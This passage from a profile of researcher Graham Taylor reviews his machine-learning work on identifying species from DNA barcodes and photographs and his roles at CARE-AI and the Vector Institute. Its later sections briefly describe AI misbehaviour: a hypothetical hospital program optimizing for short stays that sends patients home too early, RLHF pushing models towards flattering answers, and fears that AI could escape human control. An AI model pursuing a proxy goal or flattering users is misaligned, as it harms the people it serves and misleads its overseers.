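The improvement for photographs is large, but "unseen" here means only that the species had no labelled specimens in the training data. The system could still look up such species among labelled references during the test, so these figures do not measure whether it can recognise a species as new to science. The last row covers the common situation where a library has a species' barcode but no picture. In that case, CLIBD correctly identified only about one in eight unseen specimens.

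Species names form a hierarchy, which ordinary space represents poorly. In *Hyperbolic Multimodal Representation Learning for Biological Taxonomies*, Gong, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore moved the embeddings into a curved space, which has more room further from its centre, as a family tree has more branches further from its root. When both models were trained on the same 36,000 specimens, a small set, their best version identified 63.2 per cent of unseen species from DNA and CLIBD identified 60.6 per cent. CLIBD was still better with photographs.

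Taylor has also tried using written descriptions. Lesperance, Ratnasingham and Taylor (2025), in *Taxonomic Reasoning for Rare Arthropods*, had the language model GPT-4o describe a photograph and then classify the animal using passages from Wikipedia and Wikispecies. They instructed it to stop at the most specific level the evidence supported. Out of 240 animals, it named the genus of only three, all correctly. GPT-4o working directly from the photographs named a genus every time and was right 44 per cent of the time. The description-based system made fewer mistakes but was too cautious to be much use below the level of order.

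### BarcodeMamba+ and fungi

Fungi have fewer visible features than insects, so identification depends almost entirely on DNA. Up to 93 per cent of collected samples have no species label. Gao, Lowe and colleagues (2025), with Taylor as last author, built *BarcodeMamba+* for this problem. It replaces the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model that reads a sequence in order, carries a hidden state from one step to the next, and needs less computation than a transformer.

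The network first learns to predict the next piece of each sequence from the pieces before it, using 5.23 million fungal barcodes without their labels. It then trains on the labelled ones, with two adjustments. The first penalises a wrong species prediction less if the genus is right, and the second gives rare species more weight. Gao and colleagues found that the adjustments raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 and 4.1 percentage points.

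The table gives accuracy at the species level on three test sets.

| Method | Yeasts | Filamentous fungi | MycoAI benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST | 75.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% |
| Convolutional network | 67.6% | 31.4% | 72.6% |
| BarcodeBERT | 59.1% | 27.7% | 58.9% |
| BarcodeMamba+ (12 million weights) | 80.6% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| BarcodeMamba+ (49 million weights) | 83.6% | 50.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column, for filamentous fungi, is by far the most informative because only 6 per cent of those barcodes also occur in the training data, compared with 87 per cent in the yeast set and all of those in the MycoAI benchmark. The larger model gets half the species wrong on this harder set, even though the test leaves out species that were absent from training. It is still much more accurate than BLAST, and the smaller model takes 8 milliseconds per sample, compared with 209 for BLAST. BarcodeBERT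 was at a disadvantage because it had been trained on invertebrate barcodes.

Learning from unlabelled data first helped less than one might expect, raising the smaller model's score on filamentous fungi from 43.2 to 46.5 per cent. Making the network bigger stopped helping at around 50 million weights, and a version with 140 million was worse at identifying species.

### BarcodeMAE+

BarcodeBERT wastes part of its capacity on placeholders, which make up half of its input during training but never appear when someone uses the network on a real barcode. BarcodeMAE+, from September 2026, removes the hidden words before the main network, the encoder, processes the sequence. A second network, the decoder, is used only during training. It receives the encoder's output along with the placeholders and fills the gaps.

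The encoder also has a summary token, an extra position in the input whose output represents the whole barcode. Filling gaps does not directly train this token, so Safari and colleagues added a second task, predicting the genus. Of the insect barcodes used in this stage, 15.9 per cent have a genus label, and the rest are used only for filling gaps.

On unseen species in BIOSCAN-5M, the system identified the correct genus 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for BarcodeBERT trained on the same collection and 58.7 per cent for BLAST in the 2024 paper. Part of the gain over BarcodeBERT comes from the genus labels, which BarcodeBERT did not have. In a version with no summary token and no labels, removing the placeholders from the encoder raised accuracy from 51.3 to 66.7 per cent. With the summary token but without the genus task, accuracy was 47.5 per cent.

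The results on fungi were closer. BarcodeMAE+ identified the genus of 73.2 per cent of yeasts, compared with 70.5 per cent for MycoAI-BERT, a network trained with labels throughout. It was slightly behind on filamentous fungi, with 63.1 per cent compared with 64.2. Safari and colleagues had removed every test sequence that also appeared in the training data, which left only 526 yeasts.

They acknowledged that they had used results on the test data to choose the weight of the second task, because neither dataset had a suitable separate set for this. Using the test data this way probably inflated the scores somewhat. They also had not tested the system on plants or tried training the encoder further for particular tasks. Monireh Safari and Millan Arias designed and built the system, while Taylor, Lowe, Chang and Kari advised on the experiments and edited the paper.

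### BIOTRAM: counting insects in mixed samples

Ecologists need to know which species are present and how many individuals there are of each. Sorting a trap's contents and barcoding every insect gives good counts but takes a lot of work. Metabarcoding is much cheaper because a laboratory extracts and sequences the DNA of the whole sample at once. It produces a number of reads, or copies of a barcode, for each BIN, but this is a poor guide to the number of insects. A large beetle may release more DNA than a midge, and the chemical reaction that copies the DNA works better for some species than for others.

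Boehly, Lowe and colleagues addressed this problem in *BIOTRAM* (November 2026), with Taylor as last author and Hebert and Steinke among the co-authors. They assembled 1,188 bottles from 578 sites for which they had both metabarcoding results and counts from individual barcoding, a total of 800,875 specimens. The BIN with the most reads was also the most abundant in only 13.8 per cent of the bottles. About half of the BINs that metabarcoding detected in a bottle had no specimens in it and were detected because of contamination and other errors.

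The model follows the steps in the laboratory. For BIN i, it assumes that

readsᵢ ∝ nᵢ · mᵢ · exp(aᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of specimens, mᵢ is the DNA that each contributes, and aᵢ describes how well the reaction copies it. If two species both have 1,000 reads, but one yields 500 reads per specimen and the other 20, the estimates are 2 and 50 specimens. The network learns m and a, divides the reads by the resulting yield, and multiplies the result by the probability that the BIN is really present.

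BIOTRAM predicts the yield from the barcode because 60 per cent of the BINs occur in only one bottle, too few for a simple table of yields to work. For a rare species, the network can use what it has learned about the species' relatives. A version of the group's earlier BarcodeBERT model, trained further on body sizes from 639,751 photographs, estimates the insect's size, and BarcodeMamba, another of the group's earlier models, supplies the barcode's embedding. Another part of the network compares all the BINs in a bottle, because they compete for the same chemicals.

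Boehly and colleagues tested the model on 89 bottles. They measured the difference between the estimated and true proportions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical.

| Method | Divergence | Mean count error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportions of reads | 0.3586 | – |
| Assuming that all BINs are equally common | 0.3174 | – |
| Earlier statistical model | 0.1947 | 1.498 |
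| Generic transformer | 0.1257 | 0.723 |
| Simple multilayer network | 0.1234 | 0.737 |
| TabICLv2, a general model for tables | 0.1238 | 0.704 |
| BIOTRAM | 0.1200 | 0.699 |

Raw reads did worse than assuming every BIN was equally common. Training any neural network on the new dataset gave most of the improvement. Building in the chemistry, as BIOTRAM does, added a small further gain, but BIOTRAM was the worst of the networks when trained on 216 bottles or fewer. TabICLv2 was better at identifying which BINs were present, but needed about 400,000 times as much computation per bottle.

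All the models became less accurate under new conditions. BIOTRAM's divergence rose to 0.161 for a region missing from the training data and to 0.186 for bottles collected later than any in training, though it still did better than the alternatives. On 15 Swedish bottles that another laboratory had processed, the earlier statistical model estimated the proportions better, with a divergence of 0.203 against BIOTRAM's 0.219, but its error in the counts was much larger.

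The test bottles were also easier than many real ones. In about half of the full collection, technicians had only estimated by eye the count of at least one very abundant species, and Boehly and colleagues left those bottles out of the test because they lacked exact counts. BIOTRAM also needs the total number of insects in the bottle, which the team expects a monitoring programme to know. Photographs could supply that number. Orsholm and colleagues, again with Taylor as last author, had photographed whole trays of unsorted insects and outlined more than 17,000 of them by hand and with software, so that others could train programs to count them.

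## CARE-AI, leadership at the Vector Institute and public views on AI risk

Since 2018 Taylor has worked on the ethics of AI as an organiser and public speaker as well as a researcher. A network that helps a hospital decide which patients to send home can do far more harm than one that misidentifies a midge. Responsible AI means building and using AI with attention to privacy, bias, accountability and social benefit. AI safety, the prevention of serious harm from AI, also covers loss of human control. Alignment, usually counted as part of AI safety, means making an AI system pursue what people intend.

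The hospital program shows how these differ. Responsible AI covers whether patients agreed to the use of their records, whether the advice is as good for the old as for the young, and who is accountable for mistakes. Alignment concerns whether the program is optimizing for recovery, as the doctors want, or only for the short stays that its training rewarded. If it is optimizing for short stays, it will send people home too early, even if every patient gave consent and it treats all groups alike. Safety includes that problem and others. For example, a well-aligned program may still fail on a disease it was not trained on, and staff need to be able to notice and overrule it.

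### CARE-AI

Guelph announced its Centre for Advancing Responsible and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (CARE-AI) in December 2018, with Taylor as academic director. Almost 90 researchers from across campus would take part, according to the University of Guelph's *U of G Launches Ethical Artificial Intelligence Centre*, and people from universities and industry would sit on an advisory panel. The centre planned to apply machine learning to Guelph's traditional strengths, such as animal health, food and the environment, and to influence public policy. Andrew Bailey, a philosopher and associate dean, expected humanities scholars to work on moral and legal questions, such as whether AIs could have emotions or consciousness and how people would deal with machines that had begun to design themselves. He admitted this sounded like science fiction but thought the technology was already in sight.

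Taylor ran CARE-AI's academic side alone until September 2020, when Gus Skorburg became co-academic director. Skorburg, a philosopher who works on the ethics of data science and on moral psychology, had come to Guelph that January. In the University of Guelph's *Philosophy Prof. Joins CARE-AI Leadership* (2020), Taylor said the plan from the start had been to add a leader with a background in the human side of AI. Skorburg said CARE-AI was one of few centres in Canada with an equal balance of ethical and technical expertise in its leadership.

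Three other newcomers joined that year, according to the University of Guelph's *New Faculty in CARE-AI* (2020). Lei Lei works on machine learning for controlling internet-connected devices, Neil Bruce on computer vision and on AI whose decisions people can understand, and Mihai Nica on the mathematics of neural networks. Nica later wrote papers with Taylor, including a 2023 paper with Michal Lisicki on choosing training examples when some of the labels are wrong. Such research is hard to credit to CARE-AI itself, because the centre is a network of people who hold posts in other departments, and many of them would probably have done the same work without it.

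Kevin Matsui, CARE-AI's managing director, described three pillars in *How the University of Guelph Has Become a Leader in Ethical AI*, an Innovating Canada article that the university sponsored: methods (what AI could do in future), applications (what it can do now) and ethics (what people should do with it). By then the network had more than 100 members. The centre had links to a master's degree in data science and to a specialisation in AI that students can combine with another field, such as biomedical engineering. With money from TD Bank, it was also preparing Care About AI, a course for working professionals and entrepreneurs. York University lists the course as free and self-paced.

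Guelph's philosophy department has since set up a master's degree in AI ethics. Students can do an ethics audit instead of a thesis, working with AI researchers or a company to evaluate the ethics of a real project. The degree belongs to the department, but the University of Guelph's *Assistant Professor, Philosophy, Tenure Track*, a job notice from October 2026, calls for the new professor to supervise audits and contribute to CARE-AI.

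The aim of influencing policy has produced the fewest visible results. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Research* lists policy, governance, ethics and bias among the subjects CARE-AI's researchers study, but names no law or regulation they helped shape.

CARE-AI was still active in 2026. Matsui remained managing director, and the Vector Institute's profile of Taylor described him as the founder and co-director. The centre advertised for an AI developer on a two-year contract starting in July, and the notice, the University of Guelph's *AI Developer*, called it the university's primary AI research centre. The university now counts it as one of three AI hubs, alongside one for food and farming and one that forecasts the spread of disease. The University of Guelph's *Assistant Vice President, Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, a job notice from March 2026, describes a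 new senior post whose holder would set AI strategy and develop AI policy for the whole institution. That office may now provide some of the advice on responsible use that the university might once have sought from CARE-AI.

### NextAI, the Vector Institute and the OECD

Taylor took on his first prominent role outside the laboratory before CARE-AI, as an academic director of the NextAI start-up programme. In March 2017 he spoke to the Financial Post about the programme's first 20 teams. Each would receive $50,000, and could receive another $150,000 if it made good progress. Taylor said the programme could stop Canada's brain drain, according to the University of Guelph's *Computer Engineering Prof Discusses Artificial Intelligence With Financial Post* (2017).

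The same worry motivated the national AI strategy that supports Vector. Taylor became Vector's interim research director in August 2021, and the institute confirmed him in the post in September 2022, soon after the government renewed the strategy for another five years. In the Vector Institute's *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (2022), he said he would represent a community of more than 700 researchers on the senior leadership team. Garth Gibson, then Vector's president, called him "a widely trusted research community leader".

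The announcement also mentioned two of his applied projects. He and Angus Galloway had helped develop a program that measures how much of an underwater scene is covered by zebra and quagga mussels and estimates their biomass. These mussels damage ecosystems and infrastructure. The program's results could help map where they are densest. Taylor also helped with the modelling for an annual report that forecasts Canadian food prices.

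Taylor gave up the directorship at the end of 2023 to concentrate on research, and most of his papers on identifying species date from after that.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Taylor as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures, which considers the benefits and risks that AI may bring as it develops. Membership of this large group does not commit him to everything it publishes.

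### Taylor's statements in 2018 and 2022

When CARE-AI opened, Taylor told The Canadian Press that "we're still fully in control of these systems". IAPP's *University of Guelph to launch AI ethics center*, a digest for privacy professionals, reported that he went on to say this made it the right time to steer AI towards human values, "potentially before it's too late", because things could go wrong.

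Control here presumably means that people can change a system or switch it off. That is a weaker claim than that systems behave as people expect, and Taylor knew the difference well. That same year, he and DeVries published their method for detecting overconfident classifiers.

Taylor also said that any AI involves a trade-off between what the technology can do and how far people are willing to violate others' privacy to achieve it. This is a fair description of AI that learns from medical records, but not of AI that learns only from data that isn't personal, such as photographs of beetles. Differential privacy, a standard protection, adds random noise during training so that no single person's record has much effect on the finished model. More noise protects patients better but usually makes the model less accurate. Better techniques can reduce this loss of accuracy, though they rarely eliminate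 it.

By September 2022, Taylor was speaking about AI safety by name. In the University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Institute Names U of G Engineering Prof Research Director*, he said that "there are big existential questions about AI". The article connects his remark with changes to industries, workplaces and creative work, so he may have meant questions about the place of people in a world with capable machines. Although many people now use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, the remark should not be cited as a warning about extinction.

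He also said that a number of Vector researchers were leaving other areas of AI for AI safety, and that Guelph was educating the public about safety through Care About AI. This suggests that he uses "safety" broadly, to include much of what CARE-AI calls responsible AI. His tone was generally optimistic, and he described AI as a tool that helps people become more creative and as a "general-purpose technology" that can be useful in any field with data.

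### Regulation and the 2023 interview

Taylor and more than 75 other researchers and business people signed an open letter calling on federal politicians to act quickly on AI. He told GuelphToday that Canada's strength in AI research ought to make it a leader in AI policy, legislation and regulation as well, and that the technology could do both good and harm. The letter was almost certainly the one published in April 2023 in support of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill to regulate AI systems with a high impact on people. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

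Taylor's fullest statement is an interview he gave to RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank's laboratory, in the first half of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The laboratory introduced it as a conversation about the benefits of generative AI, since others had already written so much about the risks. Readers can therefore infer little about his views from what he left out.

Asked whether generative AI was hype or a revolution, Taylor said he was not sure he could call it a technological revolution rather than a sociological one. He attributed the excitement to how easy ChatGPT was to use and how many people could now use such a model. He found the scale of the new models impressive but compared it with the work of about ten years before, when researchers greatly enlarged convolutional and recurrent networks from the 1980s and 1990s. His account of that history is right, but it supports his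 conclusion only weakly. The enlarged networks changed what computers could do with images and speech, and most people in the field would call that a technological revolution, even though the main ideas were old.

Taylor described AI as "a powerful collaborator" and no substitute for human intelligence and creativity. He said collaboration works best when it goes in both directions. He attributed part of ChatGPT's success to two training steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Both are also alignment methods, but the second is well known to push models towards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

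When the interviewer asked about the environment, he said that bigger models need more energy to run and that, although hardware was becoming more efficient, he saw no sign that demand was slowing. He pointed to his research on reducing the computation that deep learning needs, and to his work on biodiversity as an example of AI that could help the environment. He recommended Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* to readers who wanted to learn about AI and human values.

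The most debatable passage is about alignment. Taylor said that the world needed better medicines, vaccines and materials, and that "we have an opportunity to align AI with human values" by giving priority to systems that serve such needs. This is sensible advice about what to build, since a society that puts its AI researchers to work on vaccines rather than addictive apps is using AI more in line with its values. But a system built for a good purpose can still behave in ways its designers did not intend, as with the hospital program that discharges patients too early.

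Drug design shows how the problem arises. A program can't test millions of molecules on patients, so it ranks them by predicted benefit. Suppose the prediction equals the real benefit plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the top molecule's predicted lead over a typical one is then error. Among 100 candidates, the top molecule has a predicted lead of about 3.5 and a real lead of about 1.8. Among 10,000, the leads are about 5.4 and 2.7. The larger search finds a better drug but exaggerates its benefit more. If the prediction leaves out something important, such as toxicity, a larger search may not find a better drug.

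This matters for Taylor's proposal because he hoped in the same interview that generative AI would "vastly widen the search spaces" open to designers. A wider search makes it more important that the program's measure of success matches what people want. In medicine, laboratory tests and clinical trials catch many mismatches, but other useful systems, including some that act on their own, have no comparable check.

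### Hinton's warnings and the Vector Institute's response

In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Taylor's doctoral supervisor and one of Vector's founders, announced that he had left Google and spoke to the New York Times about the dangers of AI. He feared that people would misuse AI and that systems more intelligent than humans might escape human control. At the end of the month he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. BetaKit reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn "risk of extinction from AI"* that about 350 executives and researchers signed it, including people from Vector.

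Hinton was also Vector's chief scientific adviser, and the institute responded within days. In a public statement on 3 May, the Vector Institute (2023) wrote that its mission did not contradict his cautions and that governments should adopt principles for the responsible use of AI. It also called it "unhelpful" either to ignore the risks or "to pause all AI research". Few people had asked for a pause on all research. The best-known open letter of that spring proposed pausing only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Vector also described Hinton's concern as one about misuse, omitting his fear of losing control of AI.

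In June the Vector Institute (2023) followed up with six principles based on earlier work by the OECD:

1. AI should benefit humans and the planet.
2. It should reflect democratic values.
3. It should respect people's privacy and security.
4. It should remain robust, secure and safe throughout its life.
5. Its developers should disclose enough for people to understand and challenge its results.
6. Organisations should be accountable for the systems they use.

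The first principle includes refusing to develop lethal autonomous weapons or manipulative ways of keeping people engaged. Most of the six principles concern responsible AI as CARE-AI uses the term, and only the fourth is mainly about safety. The introduction mentions "existential risks", but none of the principles deals specifically with a system that escapes human control.

Taylor was research director when Vector published both documents, but they present the institute's views, and neither quotes him or names him as an author. Vector's emphasis also changed. In 2024, after he left the post, its *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* promoted an article in *Science* by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that called for national bodies with the power to enforce AI standards quickly. An earlier version of the article asked companies to spend a third of their research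 budgets on safety and ethical use.

Hinton went further in October 2025, when he and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 1,500 others had signed by the time BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Yann LeCun, who worked with Taylor in New York, has disputed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, The Logic reported. Other critics say that the focus on extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination.

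Taylor has not publicly taken a side in this dispute. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Taylor told Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada's AI industry celebrates Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize*, that Hinton had "a different platform now around the AI safety issues" and that the prize would let him talk about "what he feels is very important". The remark is friendly, but it describes Hinton's priorities without stating Taylor's own. There is no known statement by Taylor from 2024 to 2026 on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The only open letter that certainly carries his name is the Canadian letter on regulation.
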